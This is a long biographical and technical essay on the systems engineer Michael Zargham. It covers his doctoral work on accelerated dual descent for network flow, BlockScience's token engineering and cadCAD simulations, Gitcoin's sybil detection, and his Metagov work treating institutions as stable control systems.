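# Michael Zargham: from network optimization to BlockScience and AI governance

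## Education, doctoral research and early work in industry

Michael Zargham is a systems engineer. According to his guest page on the podcast The AI Fundamentalists, he founded the engineering firm BlockScience, where he is chief engineer, and is research director of Metagov, a US nonprofit that studies how groups govern themselves with digital tools. His doctorate was in optimization on networks, and he has applied its methods to blockchains, institutions and, more recently, AI agents. His career bears on AI governance because he treats an AI agent as a machine that somebody builds, deploys and is responsible for, and judges it by engineering standards much older than language models.

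Those standards come largely from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measuring its state and feeding the measurement back into its inputs. The state is the set of quantities that, with future inputs, determines what the system can do next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are roughly enough: anyone who knows both, and knows what the driver will do with the pedals, can work out where the car will be. Zargham gives the general pattern in IEEE Blockchain's *A Conversation with Michael Zargham*, a podcast interview, and it fits in two lines:

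u = g(x)

x⁺ = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, u is the input and x⁺ is the next state. The function g computes the input from the state, and f describes how that input changes the system. The new state then goes back into g, forming a feedback loop. In cruise control, for example, when the car slows on a hill, the controller detects the lower speed and opens the throttle.

In a cyber-physical system, computation and the world it measures and acts on form a single feedback loop. Cruise control and a power grid with automatic switching are examples. Zargham extends the idea to systems that include people. In the same interview, he likens blockchain networks to cyber-physical systems because an engineer has to deal with the technical, computational and social layers together, and will be unpleasantly surprised if they treat only one.

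### Ceramics, a polar rover and multi-agent control

Zargham's first engineering job, which he describes in The AI Fundamentalists podcast episode *Principles, agents, and the chain of accountability in AI systems*, was at an aerospace materials startup while he was in high school. The team made ceramics from silicon carbide and carbon fibre. They mixed slurries of polymer and silicon carbide crystal, soaked carbon fibre fabric in them and put the result through two weeks of complicated heat cycles. To find out whether the composite was any good, they cut it into strips and spent another week breaking them. They then had to repeat the whole process, because one good batch guaranteed very little. Even a material that kept passing would be used in a spacecraft only with safety factors and redundancy.

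Zargham's senior design project at Dartmouth College, connected with the US Army's Cold Regions Research and Engineering Laboratory, was an autonomous rover that carried ground-penetrating radar across polar ice. He says he wrote the navigation system. The rover had to drive back and forth in a tight grid so that engineers could stitch the radar readings into a map of where people could safely go. Wind and bumps pushed it off its line, and GPS in the Arctic was poor in the mid-2000s. This is a classic control problem. The state is roughly the rover's position, heading and speed, the inputs are commands to the wheels, and the controller has to hold the line using measurements that aren't fully reliable. Zargham still uses the rover as his main example when he discusses who is accountable for an AI agent.

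His description fits a robot named Yeti. Geo-Summit's *Yeti*, a project record for polar fieldwork, describes a 70-kilogram, four-wheel-drive machine that Dartmouth engineering students were building under the roboticist Laura Ray. A radar expert at the same Army laboratory provided the design requirements. The robot was meant to find crevasses under the snow before supply convoys drove over them. The target was to tow the radar more than 10 kilometres over rough snow in under two hours on one charge, following GPS waypoints. The record does not name the students, so the match is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

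If this is right, Zargham may well have designed and tested the navigation, but others wrote at least part of the software that went into the field. *We're Back* (2008), an April post by a member of the Yeti team, says that at the end of the winter the GPS functions did not exist and the robot was not ready to drive outside. Two remaining members were then working around the clock to finish it for a trip to Greenland. The robot was still in use two years later. *We're going to Antarctica!* (2010), from the same blog, announced a month at McMurdo Station to attempt the first autonomous radar survey in Antarctica.

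During college Zargham also worked with Reza Olfati-Saber, a specialist in multi-agent systems. Researchers in that field write rules that let a group of machines do something useful together, even though each machine senses only its own surroundings. Olfati-Saber introduced him to Ali Jadbabaie at the University of Pennsylvania, who was applying similar mathematics to machines and to social and economic systems. Jadbabaie became his doctoral adviser, and Alejandro Ribeiro was his second adviser. By Zargham's account in IEEE Blockchain, his research at Penn included packet routing, cascading failures and the response to pandemics.

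Zargham's dissertation, *Fast, Distributed Optimization Strategies for Resource Allocation in Networks* (2014), starts from a trade-off that any spread-out organization faces. Information is held in many places, and gathering more of it leads to a better decision, but gathering it takes time and messages and delays action.

### Routing flow with prices

Distributed optimization means solving one shared problem by having many nodes compute with local information and exchange messages with neighbours. The problem at the centre of Zargham's doctoral work is network flow. Some nodes supply a good (or data) and others consume it. Write bᵢ for the net supply at node i, positive at a source and negative at a sink; the bᵢ must add up to zero. Sending x units over link e costs φₑ(x), and each extra unit costs more than the one before. The task is to choose the flow on every link so that the total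 cost is as low as possible while every node stays in balance:

minimize Σₑ φₑ(xₑ) subject to Ax = b

The matrix A has a row for each node and a column for each link, with 1 where the link leaves the node and −1 where it enters. So Ax = b means that the flow out of each node minus the flow in equals what the node supplies.

Someone who can see the whole network could solve this with a standard solver. Without that view, the balance conditions are hard to satisfy, because changing the flow on one link unbalances the two nodes it connects, and correcting those unbalances others.

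The usual way out is to turn the balance conditions into prices. Suppose a separate haulier runs each link. The haulier on the link from i to j collects λᵢ for each unit taken away from node i and pays λⱼ for each unit left at node j. A sensible haulier keeps adding flow until the cost of one more unit eats up the margin:

φₑ′(xₑ) = λᵢ − λⱼ

That takes two prices and one cost function, all available locally. The problem is now to find prices instead of flows, and mathematicians call this the dual problem.

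At first the prices will be wrong and the flows won't balance. The imbalance at node i is

gᵢ = outflow − inflow − bᵢ

and this quantity is also the slope of the dual function with respect to λᵢ. So a node can improve its price by a small step against the slope, replacing λᵢ with λᵢ − αgᵢ, where α is the step size. Where goods pile up, gᵢ is negative, the price rises and the hauliers carry more away. Nobody needs a map of the network.

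This works, but very slowly. The slope shows which way to move but gives little information about how far. The same step size has to be used in every direction, and a step long enough to make good progress in the flat directions will overshoot in the steep ones. Information about a shortage also travels only one link per round.

Newton's method deals with this by using curvature. It collects the second derivatives of the dual function in a matrix H, the Hessian, and finds the step d by solving Hd = −g. For network flow, H has a convenient shape: the entry for two different nodes is zero unless a link joins them. Each node can therefore fill in its own row by asking its neighbours. Solving the equation is where the convenience ends. The inverse of such a matrix is usually full, which means that the right price change at one node depends on imbalances everywhere. (Strictly, H has no inverse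 at all, because raising every price by the same amount changes no flow. A pseudoinverse, which ignores that one direction, takes its place.)

Jadbabaie, Asuman Ozdaglar of MIT and Zargham had published one solution in 2009, in which nodes repeatedly average with their neighbours until they settle on a Newton step. This method required the nodes to exchange many messages.

### Accelerated Dual Descent

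The better answer came two years later. Zargham, Ribeiro and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerated Dual Descent for Network Optimization*, split the Hessian into H = D − B. The diagonal matrix D holds what concerns each node alone, and B holds the connections between neighbours. Pulling D out gives

H = D^(1/2) (I − X) D^(1/2), with X = D^(−1/2) B D^(−1/2)

For an ordinary number x between −1 and 1, 1/(1 − x) equals 1 + x + x² + x³ and so on. The same expansion works for the matrix X here, again leaving aside the direction in which all prices rise together. The exact Newton step then becomes an endless sum:

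d = −[D⁻¹ + D⁻¹BD⁻¹ + (D⁻¹B)²D⁻¹ + …] g

Accelerated Dual Descent, or ADD, cuts the sum off. The version ADD-N keeps the terms up to the Nth power of D⁻¹B and drops the rest. (The published paper prints D^(−1/2) for the outer factors of H and asks the bᵢ to sum to 1. Both are slips, and neither affects the algorithm.)

Truncating the series is useful because each term has a definite reach. B links only neighbours, B² links nodes two hops apart, and so on. ADD-0 therefore needs only the node's own imbalance and diagonal entry, ADD-1 also needs those of its neighbours, and ADD-N needs information from up to N hops away. By choosing N, the engineer sets the dissertation's trade-off between gathering information and acting on it.

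A network small enough to solve by hand shows the effect. It has four nodes, links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and a cost of x²/2 for a flow of x on any link. One unit must go from node 1 to node 4. All of it has to cross 3–4, but it can reach node 3 directly or through node 2. The total cost is lowest when a little more flow would add the same cost on either route. This happens with 2/3 on the direct link and 1/3 through node 2, since 2/3 = 1/3 + 1/3. The total cost is then 5/6, compared with 1 if everything goes directly.

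When all prices start at zero, nothing flows, so g = (−1, 0, 0, 1). With these costs, D counts the links at each node (2, 2, 3 and 1) and B has a 1 for each linked pair. One ADD-0 step with α = 1 gives the prices (1/2, 0, 0, −1). Node 2 then receives half a unit and passes none of it on, while node 3 sends out half a unit more than it gets. ADD-1 adds the one-hop term (0, 1/4, −1/6, 0), which adjusts the prices at nodes 2 and 3 for their neighbors' initial imbalances. The largest imbalance after the step is 0.25 with ADD-1, compared with 0.5 with ADD-0.

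| After one step | Flow 1→2 | Flow 1→3 | Flow 2→3 | Flow 3→4 | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD-0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| ADD-1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 5/6 | 0.25 |
| ADD-2 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 13/12 | 0.21 |
| Optimum | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The second hop helps much less than the first. Looking further ahead reduces the number of steps, but the table doesn't show that it may not reduce communication. When costs are quadratic, H never changes, and one full step of ADD-1 leaves exactly the same imbalance as two full steps of ADD-0 and takes about as many rounds of messages.

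The results were similar on larger networks. Zargham and colleagues ran ADD on random graphs and counted the local exchanges of information needed to bring the imbalance below 10⁻¹⁰. Over 50 trials with 25 nodes and 75 links, ADD-2 was the best version on average, but only by about 10%. ADD needed about a tenth as many exchanges as the averaging method from Zargham's own 2009 work, and about a hundredth as many as plain gradient descent. Its lead grew with the size of the network, up to the largest they tried, which had 100 nodes and 1,000 links.

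They also proved that, with a small enough fixed step, ADD's prices approach the optimal ones for every N, provided the network is not bipartite. (A bipartite network is one whose nodes fall into two groups with links only between the groups. The triangle 1–2–3 rules that out in the example.) This guarantee is no stronger than the one for gradient descent. A stronger theorem applies close to the optimum and for a large enough N. There the main term in the bound on the imbalance shrinks in proportion to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each fraction the square of the one before. This quadratic convergence is what makes Newton's method attractive. But the bound also has terms that come from cutting off the sum, and they leave a small remainder that further steps are not guaranteed to remove. For a start far from the optimum, an additional rule for choosing the step size guarantees a minimum amount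 of progress each time. The rule requires the nodes to estimate the total imbalance by averaging among themselves.

The speed-up over gradient descent is large, and there's no reason to doubt it on networks like those tested. Those were simulated random graphs, though, in which any node is a few hops from any other. Two hops cover very little of a long, thin network, and the paper's own estimate of how fast the dropped terms shrink gets worse as a network gains nodes and grows longer from end to end. In *Fast, Accurate Second Order Methods for Network Optimization*, Tutunov, Bou Ammar and Jadbabaie (2015) argued that the accuracy of the approximation limits what locally computed Newton methods can do. They proposed a more accurate distributed solver for the equations behind the Newton step. One of the three was Zargham's adviser, so the research group was improving on its own method.

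### Queues that act as prices

Packets in a communication network arrive at random and wait in queues, and a routing rule must first keep those queues from growing without limit. An older algorithm called backpressure does this without knowing the arrival rates. Two neighbouring nodes compare their queues for each destination and give the link's whole capacity to the destination with the largest difference. Backpressure can handle any traffic that some routing policy can handle.

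Backpressure is slow to find good routes. *Accelerated Backpressure Algorithm* (2013) explains that this is because backpressure is a noisy form of the price adjustment described above, with queue lengths as the prices, and so converges at the pace of a gradient method. A long queue is a high price for taking packets away. Zargham, Ribeiro and Jadbabaie replaced the gradient step with the ADD step, still using only nearby information, and proved that the queues remain stable. In their simulations the new version converged significantly faster, especially when arrival rates changed over time. This case matters most in practice because a slow algorithm is still adjusting to the old traffic pattern when the new one arrives.

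The equivalence is arguably more interesting than the speed. Each node can observe its own queue, and queues carry enough information to coordinate the whole network. Zargham later described his research aim as "simple local algorithms with provable relationships to desirable well-defined global properties", in a first-person biography that survives in the aggregator Cypherhunter's profile, *Michael Zargham*. Backpressure is a very clear example, and it has a great advantage over systems that involve people because routers follow the rule they are given.

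### Data science in industry

Zargham worked on business decisions both before and after his doctorate. This account of that work relies on his own short biographical notes. According to one, in Coursalytics' executive education listing *Michael Zargham*, his earliest such work was in 2005, when he developed algorithms to infer the effect of word of mouth on companies' decisions to license enterprise software.

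This is close to the reverse of the flow problem, in which a network engineer knows the links and chooses the flows. Here the analyst knows who bought what and has to infer whether any buyer influenced another. It is often impossible to tell from purchase records alone whether two firms licensed the same product because one recommended it to the other or because both had the same need in the same year. The note gives no method or results, so it is impossible to judge how well his algorithms distinguished these cases.

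According to the same note, he designed data-driven decision systems and built a data science team at a media technology firm. He told IEEE Blockchain that in academic work he felt he was solving toy problems that might someday matter to an application, while industry teams were too absorbed in that week's problems. He founded BlockScience to work somewhere between the two.

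## BlockScience, token engineering and cadCAD

Zargham set up BlockScience to work between academic research and industry, most likely in October 2017. PL Network's *BlockScience*, a company profile on a blockchain job board, gives the year as 2017, and BlockScience celebrates its birthday on 21 October. October 2018 would be too late, because Zargham's slides for an April 2018 talk at Penn, *On Engineering Economic Systems* (2018), already list a research team and a page of current and former clients.

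BlockScience sells design and analysis. It models the economic and governance rules of a client's system before launch and monitors how they work afterward. According to PL Network, its clients include companies, nonprofits, universities and governments, and its engineers work alongside ethnographers and economists. Its early work was on blockchains, as its name suggests. By late 2025 the firm had dropped the word "blockchain" from its short description of itself, and it now offers systems engineering for "high-reliability organizations", a term that usually means operators such as air traffic control, where failures have serious consequences.

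A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies and update by common rules, with no single operator. A token is an entry in the ledger that somebody can own and transfer. It may stand for money, a vote or the right to use a service. Token engineering uses engineering methods to design and test the rules and incentives of such systems. In *Engineering Token Economy with System Modeling*, a thesis that Zargham helped to supervise, Zhang (2019) complained that most token projects relied on business narratives and had no way to test their promises.

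### Rules that nobody can break

Unlike routers, people in a token system have their own plans. Zargham told IEEE Blockchain that "they can do anything they're allowed to do". That limit is useful to a control engineer because the computers running a blockchain check each transaction against the rules and discard it if it fails, so a forbidden action never changes the ledger. In most social systems, people can break a rule and face the consequences later.

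This adds one condition to the control equations u = g(x) and x⁺ = f(x, u). The input u must belong to U(x), the set of actions admissible under the rules in state x. The engineer writes U and f, but the participants supply most of g, which the engineer can only guess at. Zargham calls this a generalized dynamical system. Its state can be any data structure, such as a list of accounts, not only a set of numbers.

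*Generalized Dynamical Systems*, a working note for users of BlockScience's software, uses a king on an empty chessboard as an example. The state is the king's square. The king has nine admissible moves in the middle of the board, counting standing still, and four in a corner. Working out where the king could be doesn't require knowing the player's intentions. From a corner, it can be on any of 4 squares after one move, any of 9 after two and any of the 64 after seven. These squares are the reachable states. In general, if R is the set of states the system could be in now, the set for the next step consists of f(x, u) for every state x in R and every admissible action u in U(x).

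If all reachable states share some property, the system keeps that property whatever the participants do. In *A State-Space Modeling Framework for Engineering Blockchain-Enabled Economic Systems*, Zargham, Zhang and Preciado (2018) proved that the supply of Bitcoin has such a property, without assuming anything about what participants want. A payment takes from one balance exactly what it adds to others, so it leaves the total unchanged. New coins come only from the reward for adding a block of transactions to the ledger. The reward is 50 coins for each of the first 210,000 blocks and halves after every further 210,000. The total is therefore the sum of the rewards so far, and it levels off just short of 21 million.

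They also proposed something more ambitious. Let V(x) measure how far the system is from a target, and write the rules so that every admissible action satisfies

V(f(x, u)) ≤ γV(x), with γ below 1

Each action then shrinks the distance by at least a fixed fraction. The idea comes from Lyapunov's method for proving stability, which means that a system that starts near an equilibrium stays near it. An engineer working on a physical machine has to find a V that suits the machine, but on a blockchain the engineer can choose V first and write the rules to suit it.

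However, the inequality covers only the actions people take, and they may take none. Bitcoin's rules, for example, can stop a participant from collecting too large a reward, but they can't make anyone participate. Zargham and colleagues wrote that if the rules make transactions unprofitable, transactions may halt and time in the system effectively stops. They concluded that limiting actions may not be enough without attention to incentives.

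Incentives have limits of their own. Zargham told IEEE Blockchain that clients often needed help to see that they couldn't simply program a system to do what they wanted, because something like conservation of energy applies to economic value too. A token for Sweetbridge, an early client in supply-chain finance, makes a good example. Users who locked up tokens received a discount on platform fees, and the formula in his 2018 slides amounts to

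discount = φ × (share of locked tokens) / (share of fees)

With φ at 20%, a user who pays a tenth of all fees and holds a tenth of the locked tokens gets 20% off. Doubling the user's share of the locked tokens to a fifth raises the discount to 40%. All discounts together still come to 20% of all fees, so everybody else's discounts shrink. (The total can fall short when very few users have locked tokens, since nobody can get more than 100% off.) Sweetbridge could promise only the total discount, not any particular user's share of it.

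### Bitcoin's difficulty rule

The best-known feedback rule in the field is the one that sets the pace of Bitcoin. Computers known as miners compete to add the next block by making enormous numbers of guesses, and a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total computing power. The difficulty D determines how many guesses a block takes on average. The target is ten minutes a block, so 2,016 blocks should take 14 days. After every 2,016 blocks the software compares the time they took, T days, with the target:

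D⁺ = D × 14/T

If computing power rises by 25%, the next 2,016 blocks take 14/1.25 = 11.2 days, or eight minutes each. The difficulty then goes up by a factor of 14/11.2 = 1.25, and the block time returns to ten minutes. The rule works without information about who the miners are or why they bought more machines.

It also rewards miners for buying more computing power. A miner that had 10% of the total and added none now has 8%, and earns a fifth less for the same electricity. As a group, the miners are running 25% more computing power for the same number of new coins. They would all save money if they all cut back, but each one gains by expanding. In *Foundations of Cryptoeconomic Systems*, Voshmgir and Zargham (2020) describe this as two simultaneous games. The miners play against each other, and as a population they play against the network, whose only move is to set the difficulty.

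Zargham thinks the open-ended incentive was right for Bitcoin's early days, when there were few miners and the ledger badly needed protection, but he asks whether it still is. Each added unit of computing power uses energy, and it may add little security if a few mining pools or regions control much of the total. He doesn't expect the incentive to change, because part of Bitcoin's appeal is that its rules rarely do. Changing this one might reduce confidence in Bitcoin even if it made the ledger safer.

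The rule meets its specification of ten minutes a block, so an engineer who checked only for that would never find this problem.

### Who is responsible for the outcome

Voshmgir and Zargham distinguish three levels that the Bitcoin example combines. The micro level is what individuals do under the rules. The macro level is what an observer can measure about the whole system, such as security, price or the distribution of wealth. At the meso level, between the two, people choose targets and set policy. Nobody can adjust a macro quantity directly, so policymakers can only change the rules and wait to see how individuals respond.

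In his 2018 talk, Zargham showed data on an odd response by players of CryptoKitties, a game on the Ethereum blockchain in which players breed digital cats. The game paid a fixed fee to whoever triggered a birth. Within weeks, players had written programs that specialized in triggering births, using only admissible actions. Each cat could be born only once, so these programs raced each other, and the losers still paid the transaction charge. Some programs did far better than others, although the fee was the same for all.

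Developers often reason about such systems as if everyone in them were purely selfish. Voshmgir and Zargham doubt this, citing research which implies that purely selfish miners would break up existing Bitcoin mining pools. Their larger complaint is that developers treat the technology as neutral. The paper focuses mainly on what it calls purpose-driven tokens, which reward people for work toward a common goal without a manager to direct them. The original example is Bitcoin's coin, which pays miners to keep the ledger accurate. Zargham compares such a token to a general contractor who gets separate subcontractors to finish one building. But somebody has to choose the goal, and Voshmgir and Zargham acknowledge that the choice is subjective, so a programmer who writes the reward rule is making policy.

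If so, the programmer has an engineer's responsibilities. Here Zargham draws on Nancy Leveson, an aerospace and systems engineer at MIT whose book *Engineering a Safer World* he gives to clients and staff. He takes from her the idea that safety has to be managed for as long as a system operates, by people who watch how it affects its users and can still change it. Voshmgir and Zargham liken token systems to power grids and transport networks, where people outside the engineers' control can create unsafe conditions in counterintuitive ways. Critics of the comparison say that blockchains have attackers. Voshmgir and Zargham reply that power grids have them too, and that grid engineers plan for attacks.

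Zargham concludes that governments should regulate token systems as infrastructure. He argues that fixed rules like those in finance won't work because designers can build too many different things. A regulator could instead ask whether the builders followed a sound process and protected users from dangers they couldn't be expected to assess, just as drivers aren't expected to inspect a bridge before they cross it. He dislikes the attitude "If you can't check it for yourself, then just deal with it," which he found among blockchain developers.

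This seems right about users but is harder to apply to builders, because Bitcoin, unlike a bridge, has no owner. In his 2018 slides, Zargham asks who should monitor automated economic agents, who should shut them down and whether they need something like a professional engineering licence, but he doesn't answer these questions. Bridge inspectors also have reliable ways to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and a regulator of token systems would need some equivalent.

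### How a cadCAD study runs

cadCAD, short for complex adaptive dynamics computer-aided design, is a Python package for simulating generalized dynamical systems. BlockScience wrote it for its own use and later made it open source. An early version, *SimCad*, includes a warning not to publish it.

The modeller first lists the state variables, which for Bitcoin's difficulty rule might be the difficulty, the total computing power and the price of a coin. The modeller then writes policies, which correspond to g and produce the inputs. One policy might draw a random electricity price, and another might have miners buy machines whenever mining is profitable. Update functions correspond to f and apply the inputs to the state. The modeller arranges the policies and update functions in blocks. In each time step, cadCAD executes all the blocks in order, starting each one from the state that the previous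 block produced.

Because some inputs are random, the modeller runs the simulation many times. A parameter sweep repeats these runs with different settings. Zargham divides the settings into controlled variables, which the designer chooses (such as the length of the adjustment period), and uncontrolled variables, which describe behaviour or the environment (such as how quickly miners respond to profit). The purpose is to find the range of uncontrolled conditions in which a design still meets its requirements, much as a bridge engineer works out which winds a bridge can withstand.

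The package still has users outside the firm. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes using it to stress-test an economy of autonomous software agents under scenarios such as flash crashes and coordinated exits.

### A subsidy for Insolar

Laskowski, Zargham and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence Based Decision Making in Blockchain Economic Systems*, published part of a real client study. Insolar, a startup of 80 people with headquarters in Switzerland, had raised $42 million by selling tokens and planned to launch its main network in 2020. It wanted to subsidize developers who wrote applications for the network, and asked how large the pool of tokens should be. The measure of success was the simulated price of the token, XNS. Leaving aside fees that later refill it, the pool after t days is

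A(t) = A₀e^(−λt)

where A₀ is the starting size and λ the daily rate of decay.

In the first round, the team tested pools of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 million XNS with λ = 0.0005, which leaves about a sixth of the pool after ten years. For each size, the team ran 100 simulations of 3,652 daily steps. Larger pools led to higher prices, with diminishing returns, while the smallest slightly lowered the price. The designers noticed that the first two or three years had a disproportionate effect on the rest, so they raised λ to 0.01 to pay the subsidy early.

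In the second round, which added pools of 10 and 50 million, the 250 million pool raised the price and did better than any other size. (The text sometimes gives it as 200 million, but the table of scenarios has 250.) Insolar could apparently get a better result from a pool that had previously done harm just by spending it sooner. Laskowski and colleagues suggested that the best size lay between 50 and 250 million, but they tested nothing between 250 and 500 million, so it could also be in that range.

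The team checked that the pool shrank exponentially and that the tokens reached developers, but this shows only that the code follows the formula. The price depends on how developers and buyers would respond to a network that did not yet exist, which nobody could verify beforehand. The team validated the model by asking expert stakeholders whether its results looked reasonable. This can catch absurd results, but not a mistake that all the experts share. Data from other networks would be of limited help, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Voshmgir and Zargham cite the economist Robert Lucas's well-known version of this argument.

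Zargham regards a model as a lens that always leaves things out. He told IEEE Blockchain that when two models contradict each other, he treats them as different views of the same thing and looks for the trade-off between them rather than declaring one right. After a system launches, engineers can compare the models with the ledger, which records every transaction, and revise both the models and the system's rules. Laskowski and colleagues include the same cycle of comparison and revision in their method. They also found the modelling useful before anyone ran a simulation, because Insolar had to turn the loose descriptions in its white papers into rules precise enough to execute, a benefit that doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour.

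This is sensible advice on how to use a model, but it helps less when a client must commit money before there are any data. Several models can also easily share one wrong assumption about people. Revision takes time, which some designs don't allow. For example, with λ at 0.01, Insolar's pool would pay out half its tokens in the first ten weeks.

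## Metagov and institutions as control systems

From about 2020, Zargham turned from designing mechanisms to asking how people govern them once they are running. Someone has to decide how to revise a system's rules after launch, and a simulation can't determine who that should be. Zargham did much of this work with people at Metagov.

Metagov grew out of a Harvard Law School seminar on governing virtual worlds. Its founders proposed it in 2019, and it became an independent nonprofit in January 2020. They had observed that users of games, social networks and blockchains could set up their own institutions, but only within the limits of the platform's software. They used the word "metagovernance" for setting those limits and managing relations between the institutions within them.

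An undated speaker biography for a Stanford Law School conference describes Zargham as a core member of the Metagovernance Project, Metagov's earlier name, and lists his affiliation with the Research Institute for Cryptoeconomics at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. He later joined Metagov's board. Metagov's *People* directory lists him as a board member alongside an executive director who took that job in 2024, so he was on the board by then or soon after. His guest page at The AI Fundamentalists, also undated, gives him the additional title of research director.

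### Fraud detection at Gitcoin

Gitcoin Grants was a crowdfunding platform for open-source software. A matching fund topped up donations using a formula called quadratic funding, which favours many small donors over a few large ones. Each donation counts by its square root, so one donation of $16 counts as 4, while $1 donations from sixteen people count as 16 in total. The textbook formula then squares the total, which widens the gap from four times to sixteen. This gives donors a good reason to pose as many people, which security engineers call a sybil attack.

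BlockScience helped Gitcoin build a detector for suspicious accounts. In March 2021 Zargham and three colleagues described how people should use it, in an article that Gitcoin (2022) later reposted. The community first defines what counts as abuse. Algorithms and users then flag suspicious accounts, human reviewers judge the flags, and sanctions follow in proportion to the offence. Human review is needed because the data are ambiguous. An account that gives less than a dollar to each of ten projects may be a bot or one of many accounts with a single owner, but it may also belong to a real person with little money, whose voice quadratic funding is meant to amplify.

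In practice, the division of labour between the algorithm and human reviewers kept shifting. Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022) recounts that in Round 9 the algorithm flagged more accounts than the reviewers could check. The team switched off matching only for accounts a human had judged fake. It also made sure no project received less than it expected, and called the extra cost the "fraud tax".

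After Round 9, Gitcoin gave voting tokens to its past users and became a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, a group that coordinates partly through rules run as software on a blockchain. Token holders could delegate their votes to stewards. After Round 11 closed in September 2021, the stewards voted to stop paying the fraud tax, so projects would lose the money that suspect accounts had attracted. BlockScience still ran the algorithm and sent the results every 12 hours, and Gitcoin Holdings, the company behind the platform, decided when to act on them. The company's script could restore an account if the algorithm later cleared it, unless a human had marked it as fake. This implies that a donation could now lose its matching funds because of a flag from the algorithm alone.

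The fraud tax was small. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 10*, put it at $14,395, about 2% of a $700,000 matching pool. For Round 11, Gitcoin reported $5,787, or 0.6% of the pool.

It is much less clear how well the detector worked. In Round 10 it removed about 9% of contributors, while a human check of 94 accounts put the share of fakes at 36%. The estimate for Round 11 was 6.4%. Such a steep drop from one quarterly round to the next probably reflects differences in measurement more than a decline in fraud. In Round 11 the detector flagged 853 accounts, about 5% of users, compared with an estimated 1,127 fakes. In the next round it flagged 27.9% of users at the same sensitivity setting, although *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that fakes had become only 2.6 times as common. Better detection can't easily explain the rest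 of the increase, so the detector was probably flagging more honest donors, though the estimates are imprecise enough to leave some doubt.

All these estimates depended on human reviewers, because nobody knew for certain which accounts were fake. Eight people made the 1,400 evaluations for Round 11, at $1.25 each, and the *GR14 Governance Brief* later called the evaluations "fairly low quality". The stewards could formally reject a round's results but had little means of checking them. In the forum discussion *[Proposal] Ratify the Results of Grants Round 10*, an organizer conceded that the calculations "kind of feel like a 'black box'". Zargham had objected to blockchain developers who expected users to check everything for themselves, and in this case even the stewards could not easily do so.

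### Why an engineer wanted an ethnographer

A control engineer can only correct what somebody measures. A blockchain records how people voted, but not the private messages in which they agreed how to vote. To study what the blockchain doesn't record, Zargham worked with Kelsie Nabben, an ethnographer of digital infrastructure. Their 2022 conference paper, *The Ethnography of a 'Decentralized Autonomous Organization' (DAO)*, presents ethnographers as a source of feedback to the organization they study.

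They followed Gitcoin for more than a year while it became a DAO. They interviewed participants, joined calls, read the forums and voted. Taking part required voting tokens. Zargham had received some for his past use of the platform, and Nabben asked around until someone on a messaging app gave her voting power. They then mapped the organization's purpose, its groups, the threats to each group and how people responded, and posted the map for members to discuss.

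The serious threats turned out to be internal. Gitcoin had given power to token holders without any system for tracking or paying the people who did the daily work. Members responded by dividing the organization into smaller groups, each with its own budget and a task such as fraud detection or marketing. Nabben and Zargham also found far less automation than the word "autonomous" suggests. A decision might start in a chat room, move to a forum and then to a voting site, and end with a few people signing a transaction by hand. The new governors were in charge of a $64 million treasury, and one of their first votes was on whether pineapple belongs on pizza (54.53% said yes).

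Zargham's firm had worked for Gitcoin for months beforehand, and its engineers had overseen the fraud detector before handing it to a Gitcoin team. He was therefore partly studying his own work, and only in one organization. The finding about automation is still believable, because anyone can follow a decision through those same tools. It is less clear whether the feedback helped. The two researchers report that some suggestions were taken up, but the map itself drew eleven heart emojis and little discussion.

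Nabben (2023), in *Governance by Algorithms, Governance of Algorithms*, argued that algorithms at Gitcoin had become political actors in their own right. Zargham usually describes an algorithm more cautiously, as a policy that somebody wrote, which keeps attention on the person who wrote it.

He also helped set a wider research agenda. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2023) lists him as one of eight contributors to its computer science section, without specifying who wrote what. That section covers private voting, secure software, and the need for better data sets and criteria for validating research on DAOs.

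### Four kinds of autonomy

The word "autonomous" in DAO can refer to the software, the members or the whole group. Zargham (2022) tried to separate these meanings in *Effective Freedom and Collective Autonomy*, slides on a chapter of Thomas Swann's *Anarchist Cybernetics*, which is about how groups without bosses can organize themselves.

Functional autonomy is Swann's term for the flexibility of a person or group inside an organization to respond to complexity as they see fit. Collective autonomy is the scope to decide and act within limits that the members set together. It is unclear from the slides whether the wording of this second definition is Swann's or Zargham's.

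Zargham noticed that Swann's functional autonomy was mostly tactical, meaning freedom to choose how to reach a given goal. He added strategic autonomy, the freedom to choose the goal. In his example of a self-driving car, the passenger wants to choose the destination (strategic) and leave the steering to the car (tactical). In an autonomous police car, the passenger may get no choice, and the collective autonomy of the public, acting through a hopefully legitimate government, overrides the individual's.

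From this he concludes that rules limiting people may be legitimate if they help the group pursue its goals, but only if those people had a say in the goals. Gitcoin did poorly by this standard in its first months, because the governors held strategic autonomy while the people doing the work had mainly tactical autonomy.

### An institution as a stable pattern

*Protocols and Institutions* (2025), the preprint of a book chapter, brings this work back to control theory. It starts from the difference between a protocol and an institution. In his slides on Swann, Zargham describes protocols as clearly stated rules that people can't ignore without in effect excluding themselves. He considers etiquette a similar mechanism. The chapter treats an institution as a lasting, predictable pattern in what people do, and defines it mathematically through a correspondence with Lyapunov stability.

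An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium never moves further than ε from it. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it.

A shared calendar shows how this might apply to people. A large group of musicians uses one rehearsal room, and members enter their slots in an online calendar before they come. Nobody fines those who don't. Let x be the share of members who just turn up, normally zero. One week the website fails, and when it comes back a fifth of the members have lost the habit, so x = 0.2. Suppose that each member now thinks of three others at random and does what most of them did last week, since a calendar is useful only if other people use it. The chance that at least two of the three skipped it is

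x⁺ = 3x² − 2x³

The share of members skipping the calendar, x, falls from 20% to 10% after one week, to 3% after two, and to 0.3% after three. In terms of Lyapunov's method, x serves as the distance V. Once x is at or below 20%, its value each week is at most 52% of the previous week's.

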